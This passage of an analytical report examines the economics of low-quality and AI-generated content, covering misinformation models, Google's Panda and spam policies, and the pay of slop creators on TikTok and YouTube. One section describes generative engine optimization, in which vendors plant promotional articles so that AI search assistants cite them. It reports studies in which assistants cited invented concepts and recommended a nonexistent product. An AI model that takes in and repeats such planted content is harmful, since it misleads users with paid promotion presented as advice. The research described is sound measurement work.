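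These shares depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured. At σ = 0.5, uninformed readers read more as false articles multiply, and total reading time is about a third higher at θ = 0.1 than at θ = 0.3. If reading time were nearly fixed (σ close to zero), the untruthful share would be 42% at θ = 0.2 and 74% at θ = 0.1, and the threshold would stay at 0.3.

In *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, a published comment on the model, Li (2025) calls this behaviour "tipping", but the untruthful share rises continuously, though steeply, from 9% at θ = 0.29 to 40% at θ = 0.25.

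### What AI changes in the model

If tools cut the cost of true and false articles by the same proportion, publishers would produce more of both and the mix, P, would stay the same. Diverting readers to AI answers doesn't change P either, because it cuts the income from both kinds, although Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet show that enough diversion can end the production of new information. The mix worsens only if θ or w falls.

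Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are confident that AI lowers θ. In their 2026 newspaper article, *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, they write that AI cuts costs most for low-quality content. They are less sure about w, because AI helps people both to disguise falsehoods and to detect them, but they presume it is helping more with disguise. In Ethosfera's interview with both economists, *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz places society in the mixed state, with plenty of good information and "a lot of garbage". Ventura-Bolet worries that it is moving towards a state with only lies.

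Neither economist has estimated θ or w. Li observes that without rough numbers, readers can't tell how large the effects might be. A rough calculation with invented costs suggests they would be implausibly large. Suppose a truthful article costs $500 to report and $100 to write, while a false one costs only the $100. Then θ is about 0.17, and every article is truthful if more than 83% of readers are informed. If generative tools cut the cost of writing to five cents, θ falls to 0.0001, and more than 99.99% of readers would have to be informed. At w = 0.7 and σ = 0.5, practically every article would be false. Plenty of publishers still pay for reporting, so the model must omit something that protects them.

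### Reputation, ranking and recognition

Reputation is the most obvious omission from Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model. They assume that what a publisher produces today doesn't affect its future profits, and acknowledge that relaxing this assumption might matter a great deal. They cite a field experiment in which concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news generally but raised demand for the most trusted sources.

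Li suggests treating reputation and legal liability as part of the cost of lying. In the invented example, a false article costs five cents to write. If it also cost the publisher $150 in expected lost readers or damages, θ would be back at 0.3. An established newspaper could easily lose that much, but the owner of a disposable site has no regular readers to lose and may be hard to sue. The threshold would then differ between kinds of publisher, and with cheap tools, disposable sites would fill with false articles long before newspapers did. Li therefore proposes better attribution and a share of revenue for validated outlets, and liability and limits on distribution to make deception more expensive for unvalidated channels.

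The model also has no search engine or feed. Readers divide their time in proportion to output, so a site with a thousand false articles gets a thousand times as much of the uninformed readers' time as a site with one. In practice, most of those thousand pages would never appear near the top of search results, so an untruthful share of 93% is much less alarming if ranking is good. If false articles attract more clicks, though, bad ranking could make things worse than the model predicts.

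Low-quality content can also be true. eHow's near-identical articles on applying for a credit card may all have been accurate. One can extend the model to such pages by redefining w as the share of readers who skip useless articles. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet make revenue proportional to the time people spend on a site, but display ads pay almost as soon as a page opens, so these readers have to recognise a useless page before they open it. For ad-funded pages, w is therefore the share of readers who can judge an article from its headline and source, which must be smaller than the share who can judge it after reading.

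Li makes a related suggestion to replace the division into truths and lies with a scale of quality, and guaranteed detection with a probability that readers notice a fake. More realistic fakes would then lower that probability gradually. Li adds that AI lets publishers aim false stories at the people most likely to believe them, including some who would otherwise count as informed.

### Readers who choose how careful to be

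A fixed share of informed people is also unrealistic, because people decide whether checking is worth the effort. Li recommended making the share depend on how much effort checking takes. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) do this in a separate model, in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*. Producers choose high or low effort and earn the same per view either way. Readers choose whether to spend effort searching for good items or take whatever comes.

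Suppose there are 20 items and each reader has time for 10. Searching is most useful when exactly 10 items are good. A selective reader then finds all 10, and a reader who picks at random finds five. If the five extra good items are worth less than the effort of searching, nobody searches, so producers have no reason to make an effort and quality collapses. In general, collapse is certain if

M × a × (1 − a) × quality gap < cost of searching

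where M is the number of items, a is the share of them that a reader has time for, and the quality gap is how much more a good item is worth to the reader than a bad one.

The payment per view doesn't appear in this condition and matters only once searching is worthwhile, so paying all producers more cannot prevent the collapse. In one case that Chujyo and colleagues simulate, the quality gap is 3 and the search cost is 2. By their formulas, about 93% of producers make an effort in the long run, although only about 4% of readers are selective. That small share is enough because a high-quality item costs only 2 to make, while an average item earns 50. Investigative reporting is much more expensive relative to what it earns and would need a much larger share of selective readers.

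Even when conditions are favourable, the collapsed state remains possible. Readers gain nothing by searching if there are almost no good items, and producers gain nothing by making good items if almost nobody searches. In the case with 4% selective readers, Chujyo and colleagues found that quality recovered from most starting points. When the reward for effort was smaller, it recovered only if many producers were already making good items or many readers were already searching for them.

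Chujyo and colleagues keep the number of producers fixed, so they don't model a flood directly, but their condition can be applied to one. If the 20 items become 1,000 and readers still have time for 10, random picking might find almost nothing good, and searching could gain a reader up to 9.9 good items instead of five. The flood makes selectivity more valuable but also more work, because a reader who checked every item would have 50 times as many to get through. Chujyo and colleagues recommend making searching easier through better search engines, labels and recommendations, which would do most of the checking before the reader sees the list.

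## Search engines as the gate: ranking, SEO spam and Google's responses

Chujyo and colleagues would leave most of the checking to search engines, which do it by ranking pages. Few people look past the first results, so the ranking also determines which publishers get paid.

### What a position is worth

For a page that relies on search, the number of views (V in the publishing formula) is the number of searches for its subject multiplied by the share that end in a click on the page. That share depends heavily on the page's position in the results. Suppose people search for "best garden hose" 100,000 times a month, and 25% click on the first result and 2% on the tenth. At an RPM of $5, first place brings in $125 a month and tenth place $10. Moving from tenth to first is therefore worth $1,380 a year, and a publisher could spend almost that much on moving up and still profit. These click shares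 are invented, and real ones shrink when Google puts ads or an AI answer above the results.

Product searches can pay better still, because a page can carry affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader buys something through them. If 2% of visitors buy a $50 hose and the shop pays a 3% commission, a thousand visits earn $30, six times what the display ads bring in.

Search engines can't directly observe whether a page is useful, so they estimate it from signals such as the page's wording and structure, the links that point to it and the record of its site. Honest publishers work on these signals too, but a publisher can produce or buy most of them without improving the page. eHow, for example, published near-identical articles for different wordings of one question. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes people who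 buy a medical site's expired web address and fill it with casino pages, hoping to inherit its reputation. Others rent the reputation of an active site. Google's example is a third party that places payday loan reviews on a trusted educational website.

Generative tools let a publisher that already has an old web address and links try to rank for many more searches, but they don't supply the address or the links.

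### Panda

Google moved against content farms twice in early 2011. A small change in January favoured sites with original content over sites that copied theirs. Fortune's *Google changes algorithm to reduce spammy sites* (2011) reported that it changed the results of slightly over 2% of queries, and that fewer than half a percent changed enough for anyone to notice. Panda, named after the Google engineer Navneet Panda, followed in late February and was far bigger. *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (Weintraub, 2011) reported that Google expected it to affect almost 12% of searches. That is the share of searches whose results would change, not the share of pages that would drop in the rankings.

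Panda worked on whole sites, or large sections of them, rather than on single pages. A patent Google filed in September 2012 describes a version of the method. The method calculates a ratio between the links pointing to a site and the searches for that site's brand, then uses it to lower the rank of the site's pages on searches where they fall short of a threshold. Google may have used a different method in 2011, but the sitewide penalty is what matters for a content farm's economics.

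Under a sitewide penalty, a weak page can lose its owner more than it cost to produce, because it can also reduce traffic to the site's other pages. Suppose a site has 1,000 pages that each draw 1,000 views a year, and the owner adds 500 thin pages that draw 100 views each, a gain of 50,000 views. If the thin pages push the site over Google's threshold and the original pages lose a quarter of their views, the owner loses 250,000 views. At an RPM of $5, the thin pages bring in $250 a year and cost the owner $1,250 in lost revenue, not counting the cost of producing them. The penalty is less effective against an owner who spreads thin pages over hundreds of disposable sites, which may be one reason why AI-run farms use thousands of small sites rather than one large site like eHow.

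Early reports suggested that Demand Media had escaped harm from Panda. Weintraub cited data from Sistrix, a German company that tracks search rankings, showing damage to Mahalo but not to its competitor, Demand Media's eHow. Google extended Panda worldwide in April. In a statement published by TheDomains (2011), Demand Media then conceded that the changes had reduced search traffic to some of its sites. But it kept its financial forecast for the year and said outside estimates had "significantly overstated" the harm to eHow.

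By the time Demand Media reported its results for the fourth quarter of 2011, Panda had cut its web traffic by 25% and its share price by four-fifths, according to Adweek's *Google's 'Panda' Still a Bear for Demand Media*. Much of the fall in the shares came early, from a high of $27.38 to $8.50 by August (SiliconANGLE, 2011). The shares fell much further than the traffic, probably because investors had assumed that Google would keep sending readers for free.

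The company's revenue rose from $198 million in 2009 to $325 million in 2011, but the total included its domain-name business, which doesn't depend on search rankings. Its decisions are better evidence of how the articles fared. In the second half of 2011 it sharply cut the list of titles that freelancers could claim, which had once run to more than 100,000. It signed a deal to make videos for YouTube, and in 2013 and 2014 it bought two online art marketplaces, Society6 and Saatchi Art. It changed its name to Leaf Group in 2016, and Graham Holdings bought it in 2021 for about $323 million. That was about a sixth of its value on its first day of trading, when it still owned the domain-name business.

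Mahalo fared worse. Its visibility in search results dropped 77% after Panda and was later 92% below its old level, according to figures from the tracking firm Searchmetrics that Search Engine Land reported. A week after the update, its founder, Jason Calacanis, announced that the company would lay off 10% of its employees. He later retired the brand and abandoned the AdSense-based business model.

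### What Panda cost Google

Many of the pages that Panda demoted carried Google's own ads. Matt Cutts, who ran Google's webspam team when Panda launched, wrote in 2016 that the company "took a big enough revenue hit via some partners" that it had to disclose Panda on an earnings call. Cutts still thought the decision was right for users' long-term trust and for publishers generally.

Demand Media alone can't have cost Google that much. Fortune reported that AdSense supplied 18% of Demand Media's annual revenue, or about $36 million. If Google kept its usual 32% of the advertisers' money, it earned about $17 million a year from Demand Media's pages, and a quarter of that is about $4 million. The loss must have come from many partners.

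Panda may also have moved money towards Google. Google keeps 32 cents of each dollar advertisers spend through AdSense, but the whole dollar when the ad runs on its own results page. So if demoting a content farm wipes out a dollar of AdSense spending, Google breaks even if advertisers spend 32 cents of it on Google's own pages instead. SiliconANGLE called Google the one "giant winner" from Panda on roughly these grounds. A poster on the forum WebmasterWorld noted that in the first quarter of 2011 revenue from Google's own sites grew 32%, while revenue from partner sites grew 19%, down from 22% to 24% in each quarter of 2010.

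The dates don't fit this accusation well. Panda ran for only about five weeks of that quarter and hadn't yet gone worldwide, so it can explain little of the 32%. The slowdown at partner sites fits Cutts's account better, though it could have had other causes. Nobody outside Google can say whether Panda made or lost the company money overall. But the episode does show that Google would accept a visible loss in one line of business to protect its search results when critics were complaining loudly about them.

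Google's incentives pull in several directions at once:

- It loses searchers, and all the advertising they see, if results become bad enough for people to go elsewhere. This is the strongest reason to fight spam, but it works slowly and depends on there being somewhere else to go.
- It earns a share of the ad revenue on a useless page that runs AdSense, and nothing from a useful page that carries no ads.
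- It sells ads above the ordinary results, and a shopper who finds those results poor may click on an ad instead.
- It owns sites that compete for the same places, YouTube above all.

The YouTube deal made the last of these public. Rosenblatt, Demand Media's chief executive, said YouTube was paying the company up front, plus a share of revenue, for channels on subjects such as pets and home and garden. SEO Book's *Google Biz Dev Beats the Google Engineers Again* accused Google of subsidising Demand Media while destroying the traffic of smaller sites. SEO Book writes for those smaller sites and has a grievance, and Google could reasonably dislike Demand Media's articles and still want its videos. But the same firm made both decisions, and independent sites had no comparable deal to fall back on.

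In March 2026 Google told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), "We don't give our own products special treatment" (Google, 2026). The CMA has since decided not to rely on Google's good intentions. In June it imposed a fair-ranking requirement that covers ordinary results and AI Overviews, the AI answers above them (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*). The CMA's *Fair ranking CR final decision* also obliges Google to give publishers a working way to raise concerns about penalties and major ranking changes.

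### A year of product searches

The fullest independent record of the contest between Google and spammers is *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), which covers the year before generative tools became common in publishing and the months just after. The researchers searched for the "best" product in each of 7,392 categories, from headphones to anvils, and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They began in August 2022 and repeated the searches about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, which gave them 6.6 million results.

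Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Google, 41% from DuckDuckGo and 42% from Bing, compared with 2.35% of the pages in ClueWeb22, a research collection of popular web pages. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most pages in the collection have nothing to do with shopping. A fairer baseline is ChatNoir, a simple research search engine that ran the same queries over the collection and returned affiliate pages 18% of the time. Google's share was about 1.6 times that of ChatNoir, which uses crude text matching, has no ad business and isn't a target for spammers.

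On average, higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links, longer text, more headings per paragraph and more repetitive vocabulary. Among the examples they examined, Bevendorff and colleagues found pages that had turned into lists of products with a little filler under each. Position correlates almost perfectly with the average number of affiliate links (−0.99), but each average covers thousands of pages at that position. These features predict almost nothing about where a single page ranks, so the correlation is not evidence that adding links makes a page rise.

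Two of the researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of those in Google's results, 16% were review farms publishing low-effort reviews and another 9% were spam, while only one site did serious product testing. On Bing, 23% were spam. The two researchers disagreed about a quarter of the time, often over whether a site was a review farm or a magazine, a distinction that a ranking system has to make automatically.

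Microsoft earns nothing from AdSense, yet its search engine, Bing, had more spam in its results than Google. This suggests that Google's interest in AdSense revenue is not the main reason for spam in search results. The difficulty of filtering spam and the effort each company put into it look like better explanations, although both companies sell ads on their results pages and may tolerate spam for that reason.

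Google released eleven substantial updates during the year. Spam sites often disappeared right after an update or within the two weeks that a rollout usually takes, but affiliate pages gradually returned before the next one. Many of the spam sites were defunct by the end of the year. Google's results ended the year with less affiliate spam than they started with, and Bing cut the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages in its results by almost 70% between February and August 2023. But the vocabulary of the pages grew more repetitive on all the search engines throughout the year, so Google's removal of the worst offenders did not improve the typical page.

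The study covers only English-language searches of the one kind where publishers have the most to gain from ranking high, so its findings can't be assumed to hold for searches about train times or symptoms.

### The rule on scaled content abuse

Google changed its spam policy in March 2024. The older policy dealt with automatically generated text, but once human editors were touching up machine drafts, it was no longer clear which pages it covered. The new policy defines scaled content abuse as generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating Search rankings and not helping users", whether people, software or both wrote them. It therefore allows AI-written pages that help readers, and it can apply to a content farm staffed entirely by freelancers.

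Google had a practical reason to stop asking whether a person or an AI wrote a page. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of company blogs, found that a trained detector could tell unedited AI posts from human writing almost perfectly, but that detection based on wording became unreliable once somebody had reworded the text. It gives this as the reason policies like Google's have adapted. A rule about purpose avoids this problem, but it requires Google to decide what a publisher was trying to do, and the publisher can't check that decision against any fixed standard.

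On the same day, Google added rules against buying expired domains to exploit their reputation and against hosting third-party pages to exploit the host site's reputation. Sites that break any of these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. If a Google employee imposes the penalty manually, Google notifies the site's owner, who can request a review.

Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) predicted that the changes would cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April the company reported a 45% cut. That figure combines the March update with work Google had been doing since 2022, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new rule alone. Google made the evaluation itself and did not say how it identified low-quality content or how much there had been to begin with. If 10% of results were low-quality, a 45% cut leaves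 5.5%; if 2% were, it leaves 1.1%. Without the starting share, we can't tell whether searchers would have noticed much improvement.

The closest outside test, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), concerns a later update. It examined searches for which Google had previously warned that the results might be of poor quality. Those warnings disappeared around the time of the August 2024 core update. The results for these searches changed considerably, but the paper rated the August pages only slightly more reliable than those from June and slightly less reliable than those from March. This shows that large changes in ranking aren't evidence of better ranking, though the study selected hard cases and doesn't rule out improvement elsewhere.

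Even accurate enforcement deters cheap content farms less than it deterred expensive ones. In the earlier example, the batch of five-cent articles broke even on a tiny fraction of the views that the $15 batch needed. If Google takes three months to find and remove a site, the expensive batch has probably lost nearly all its money, while the cheap one may have recovered its cost in the first week. To make generated text unprofitable, Google would have to remove a site before it earned more than a trivial sum, or raise the price of things that text alone can't provide, such as an established web address.

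### Core and spam updates through 2026

Google announces two kinds of change to its search engine. Spam updates improve its detection of pages that break its rules, and core updates change how it ranks all pages, including those that follow the rules.

Google's spam updates now roll out faster. The August 2025 update took almost 27 days (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025), while the one released on 24 March 2026 took under 20 hours (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed*, 2026). Two more ran from 24 to 26 June and from 18 to 21 August 2026. The March and June updates did not involve the rule on third-party pages that borrow a site's reputation. Google called both a "normal spam update" and published no figures on how many pages it had removed. Gabe (2026), in *Twas The Core Before Core*, attributes the run of spam updates to people trying to game AI search. Gabe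 is a search consultant who advises sites that have lost traffic, and Google has not given that explanation.

The sites that lose rankings in core updates are easier to spot, and some of them pay for original reporting. After the December 2025 update, the Guardian's score on Sistrix's index of search visibility fell by 30 points to 228.9, the Telegraph's by 19 to 43.9 and the New York Times's by 12 to 53.3, according to PPC Land's *British news publishers face brutal rankings collapse in Google update*. The Telegraph had the largest proportional loss, about 30%, compared with 12% for the Guardian. The index estimates how prominently a site appears for a chosen set of searches, not how many visits it gets, so a newspaper can lose points on old stories that few people were reading.

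Google described that update as "a regular update designed to better surface relevant, satisfying content". It used the same words for the next November's update (Schwartz, 2026, *Google November 2026 Core Update Rolling Out*). Publishers can't use this description to work out what changed, and it would fit any outcome.

The November 2026 update ran from the 10th to the 24th, and Gabe found that most sites saw its effects on the 13th and 14th. *Google's Core Update Saw Blog Traffic Fall As Store Pages Gained* (Southern, 2026) reports that, across one agency's clients, blog posts lost rankings in the first two weeks while product and category pages gained clicks. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares the update to Google's 2011 Panda update and advises site owners to look for losses in folders and subdomains full of templated pages. One agency's clients are not a representative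 sample of the web, but if both observations hold generally, the update hurt the articles shops publish to attract searchers and sent buyers directly to store pages.

Outside evidence has also become harder to collect. Gabe warned that third-party tracking tools were erratic during the November update and relied instead on Search Console, where Google shows site owners their own search traffic. Testing Google's claims about an update therefore increasingly depends on data that Google supplies, one site at a time.

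Google announced the December 2026 core update in advance, which it doesn't usually do. *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google said the changes would improve ranking for longer and more complex questions, along with personalized results. Gabe connects the early notice to the British rules, whose requirements on significant ranking changes take effect in mid-December. Early notice helps publishers prepare for a drop in income, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the drop was deserved.

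### Spam written for AI assistants

AI assistants that search the web have given spammers a new target. These assistants combine the pages they retrieve into one answer and list some of them as references. Vendors who get pages into those answers call their work generative engine optimization (GEO). Brands pay these vendors to promote them, so unlike a content farm's pages, a GEO vendor's pages can succeed without human readers.

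New content can get into AI search answers easily. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted articles about it. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 AI search platforms tested had cited the posts. The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. On sites that the platforms favoured, articles on little-contested subjects appeared sooner, while a self-hosted blog remained uncited after a week and 40 posts. Because an invented concept has no competing pages, the test shows how AI search fills a gap, not how easily a newcomer displaces good sources.

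Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, found the trade operating on a much larger scale in China. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts posted them, and then followed the names of other clients from account to account. This led them to 3,755 accounts on three publishing platforms. In the 1,985 accounts they analyzed, they counted 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. They inferred this count, since only the two articles they bought were certainly paid for. A person who checked 153 of the labels agreed with 89% of them.

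These accounts have very few followers. On Bilibili, a video site that also carries articles, the median account had 9. Between 2024 and 2025, as Chinese AI assistants began to search the web, ranked lists with titles phrased like a buyer's question rose from 16% to 57% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotions.

Tang and colleagues then put ten buyers' questions to nine Chinese and American assistants, and traced the pages cited in the answers to nine of the questions. They counted in three ways. The strict count includes only pages by accounts in the network. The extended count adds copies elsewhere with matching titles or bylines. The broad count adds every page that names the client, some of which must be honest coverage.

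| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine together | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Baidu's assistant stands out because it draws heavily on Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the relevant clients, but only 4 of the 391 such accounts on Bilibili. Baidu has the same kind of conflict of interest that critics saw between Google and YouTube, and spammers are exploiting it.

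It is less certain whether the articles change the recommendations. In a second round of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in each category 68% of the time. The articles may not explain that high rate for obscure products, because clients that had bought more articles weren't named more often, and some had genuine coverage of their own. Answers named the client in 59% of cases when a cited page mentioned it, and in 15% otherwise. This could be because the articles worked, or because assistants cite pages about brands they would have mentioned anyway.

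In March 2026 a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast exposed the practice by getting AI assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist. Ranked lists fell from 50% of promotions by the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, and titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. The number of accounts posting promotions each month did not fall.

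## Recommender feeds and pay per view

Search engines and AI assistants work from a question the user types, but a recommender feed has only a record of what each user watched before, so the platform has to guess what to play next. It can't guess well about a new video until it has shown the video to some people.

### How a new video finds viewers

*Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026), a study of AI-made history videos on TikTok, describes the platform's feed as a balance of exploitation (giving users more of what they already like) and exploration (showing them something new). An account with no followers gets its first viewers through exploration. Platforms publish few details, but creators usually describe a series of rounds. For example, TikTok might show a new video to 300 people. If enough of them watch to the end, share it or comment, TikTok shows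 it to 3,000 more, then to 30,000. If most of them swipe away, the video goes no further.

The account pays nothing for this trial, but each of the 300 viewers loses a few seconds if the video is bad. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) puts TikTok's uploads at about 34 million videos a day. At 300 test views each, that makes about 10 billion views a day. Ten times as many uploads would need 100 billion, half the daily total that YouTube reports for Shorts, its short vertical videos. If uploads keep multiplying, platforms will have to give each video fewer test views, and a good video by an unknown creator will be easier to miss.

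The most detailed evidence on how generated videos fare comes from *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The researchers trained a TikTok account to receive AI videos by watching those to the end and skipping everything else, then followed 354 of the recommended accounts for a month. The accounts' 43,798 posts had drawn more than 4.5 billion views, about 100,000 each on average, but a small number of hits accounted for much of that. None of the ten accounts that posted most during the month was among the ten most viewed, and five of them averaged fewer than 2,500 views per post. One posted 167 videos, of which only three had more than 10,000 views. Because the researchers found the accounts through the feed, they missed any that TikTok never recommended, so the true failure rate is probably higher.

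Followers matter less in recommender feeds than on older social networks. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that posted AI-made political news and sometimes invented the events. The channels had nearly two billion views and close to two million subscribers, or about 1,000 views per subscriber, so most of the audience must have come from recommendations or search.

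Platforms also measure reactions, whether or not they are approving. Stanusch and colleagues point out that people who comment to complain about AI slop add to its engagement and so help to spread it.

### What a view pays

Each month YouTube adds up the money from ads that run between Shorts, sets some aside for music licensing and puts the rest into a Creator Pool. It divides the pool among paid creators in each country by their share of engaged views, which exclude people who swiped away at once, and each creator keeps 45% of their allotment. In YouTube's example, which uses hypothetical figures rather than actual rates, ads bring in £100,000 from 100 million engaged views and £10,000 goes to music. A Short with a million engaged views is allotted £900, and its creator keeps £405, or about 40p per thousand views.

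Until February 2027, a channel can join the programme with 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. The requirements for new channels then double to 8,000 hours or 20 million views. Creators already in the programme will need 10 million Shorts views in the previous 90 days to earn money from Shorts in a given month. YouTube doesn't count views by bots or views of other people's clips uploaded unedited.

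TikTok's Creator Rewards Program accepts accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. It pays only for videos that last a minute or more and get at least 1,000 views. According to Social Media Today, it also places a higher value on videos that match popular searches. Demand Media similarly chose its titles to match popular searches.

TikTok publishes no rates, but Armstrong (2026), in *How Much Does TikTok Pay Per View in 2026?*, estimates that it pays $0.40 to $1.00 per thousand qualified views. A video's qualified views may be only half of its public total, because TikTok leaves out short sessions, bots and viewers in some countries. Many guides still quote two to four cents per thousand views, a figure that Elev8or's *How Much Does TikTok Pay?* traces to a TikTok fund that has since closed. Both sources are posts on vendors' blogs, and their estimates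 are based largely on what creators say they earned.

Less is known about the other two platforms, Meta and X, neither of which publishes a price per view. PPC Land reported in June 2025 that Meta had paid bonuses for AI-generated posts to creators in countries including India and the Philippines. X pays verified users according to the engagement they get from other verified users, so a post that millions of unverified people see may earn very little.

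Platform payouts make up a minority of creators' income. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER that American social media creators would get 59% of their 2026 income from sponsored posts, 24.4% from platform payouts and 8.2% from affiliate links.

### Thirty videos a day

Suppose a TikTok account that already qualifies for payment posts 30 one-minute generated videos a day, or 900 a month. Most fail, a few do moderately well and ten become hits. The view counts below are invented, but their average of 7,000 falls within the range for the busiest accounts that Stanusch and colleagues followed. Suppose also that half of all views qualify for payment, at the rates Armstrong gives.

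| Result | Videos | Views each | Qualified views in total | Earnings at $0.40 per thousand | Earnings at $1.00 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 800 | 500 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Modest success | 90 | 10,000 | 450,000 | $180 | $450 |
| Hit | 10 | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Total | 900 | | 2,950,000 | $1,180 | $2,950 |

The failures earn nothing because they fall short of TikTok's 1,000-view minimum. The ten hits bring in 85% of the money.

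Whether the account makes a profit depends on what a minute of video costs to generate. The average video earns between $1.31 and $3.28. In late 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found prices for video with sound ranging from $0.08 a second for an Alibaba model to $0.40 a second for Google's Veo 3. A minute therefore cost $4.80 to $24, and the account would have lost at least $1,370 a month. If it had instead put a synthetic voice over generated still pictures, at perhaps ten cents a video, it would have spent $90 and made a profit of $1,090 to $2,860. Video models may be cheaper now, but at those prices an account had to use free trials, subsidised apps or stills to make money from TikTok's payments alone.

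The accounts in the study mostly avoided the expense of long videos, so only 13% of their videos were eligible for payment from TikTok. Most of their clips lasted five to eight seconds, the usual length of a video model's output. Some creators reached the one-minute mark by joining several versions of the same scene. In one video, children fall into a hole and a cat rescues them, and then the story repeats with slightly different pictures.

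Posting in bulk makes the income steadier as well as larger. In the example, one video in 90 is a hit, so someone who posts once a day has about a 72% chance of going a month without one, while an account that posts 30 a day is almost certain to get several. This assumes that TikTok judges each video separately and doesn't penalize accounts for repetitive posts.

### Who makes AI slop

In 2024 Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein published an early study of the trade, examining 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. They concluded that the owners wanted profit or an audience and had little interest in politics. Spam pages sent users to content farms, while scam pages advertised nonexistent products or tried to collect personal details. Facebook recommended the images to people who didn't follow the pages, many of whom seemed not to realise that the images were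 artificial. One image drew 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. These owners found their audience on Facebook but made their money elsewhere, whereas a creator in a payment programme can earn money directly from views.

Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed Chinese creators who earn from foreign platforms. One of them, Xiaonan, had lost a job at an internet company and ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. Xiaonan described this as earning from a "productivity gap", meaning that people who use AI can post far more than people who don't.

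Another creator said that China's short-video market was close to saturation, so anyone looking for new viewers had to go abroad. Some creators take a video that has already done well on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, replace the sound with AI narration in French, Indonesian or Swedish, and post it on TikTok. They may run dozens of accounts aimed at different countries, which they call an "account matrix". Copying a proven video removes much of the guesswork, and running many accounts makes losing one matter less.

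Xiaonan claimed to have earned more than $5,500 from TikTok in one month, but made the claim in a live tutorial, to viewers who might buy lessons. Many of those students were housewives, college students and people without jobs. Some creators also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street. Almost 40 of the accounts that Stanusch and colleagues followed likewise advertised AI tools or courses in their profiles. People who sell lessons profit whether or not their students do, and they have good reason to advertise the highest monthly earnings anyone has had.

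*Behind "AI slop"* (2026), a summary of later fieldwork by Tang, Wikström and two colleagues from the Australian research centre that published it, the ADM+S Centre, gives a broader range of earnings. It reports that some creators earned 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month and that a typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week. The researchers call the videos "disposable experiments" and found that creators copy viral formats, test variations before producing in bulk and quickly drop whatever fails. These creators still need skill, but they use it to find out what the algorithm rewards.

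FlowingData's *Business of making AI slop videos* quotes reporting by the Washington Post's Drew Harwell, who spoke to an Arizona creator. The creator had gone viral with an AI kangaroo at an airport and made $15,000 in three months from commissions, not views. That is several times what the TikTok account in the example earns.

### Kapwing's estimates

The most quoted figures on the size of the business come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools. In October 2025 its staff reviewed the top 100 trending YouTube channels in every country. Of these 15,000 channels, they judged 278 to be entirely AI slop, and those 278 together had more than 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and about $117 million in yearly revenue, according to Ammon News' *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*.

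The view counts are more reliable than the revenue estimates. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* explains that the revenue figures are midpoints of the ranges that Social Blade, a tracking site, estimates from a channel's views. The biggest channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, shows a realistic monkey in human situations. Kapwing credits it with $4.25 million a year and 2.07 billion views, or about $2 per thousand views. South Korea's Three Minutes Wisdom, where cute pets defeat wild animals, also comes to about $2. Advertisers pay very different prices for viewers in different countries, and Shorts earn from a pool while longer videos carry their own ads, so the same rate can't be right for both channels. Kapwing also couldn't know whether YouTube was paying them at all. If the true average were 20 cents per thousand views, the $117 million would shrink to about $12 million.

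Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through 500 Shorts, of which 104, or 21%, were AI-generated. Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reported this as 20% of YouTube videos being AI slop, but the test measured only what YouTube showed one account with no viewing history. Kapwing said it couldn't tell whether the figure reflected YouTube's algorithm or the number of such videos that people upload.

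*Measured from the feed* (2026), a later academic paper, estimates that about 6.2 billion AI videos are generated a year, based on counts that AI video companies publish and its own measurements of two services. Grok Imagine, the video generator from Elon Musk's AI company, accounts for about 3.8 billion of them. The total is 17 million videos a day, half as many as people upload to TikTok, but nobody knows how many of the generated videos reach a feed.

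### Clickbait and quality

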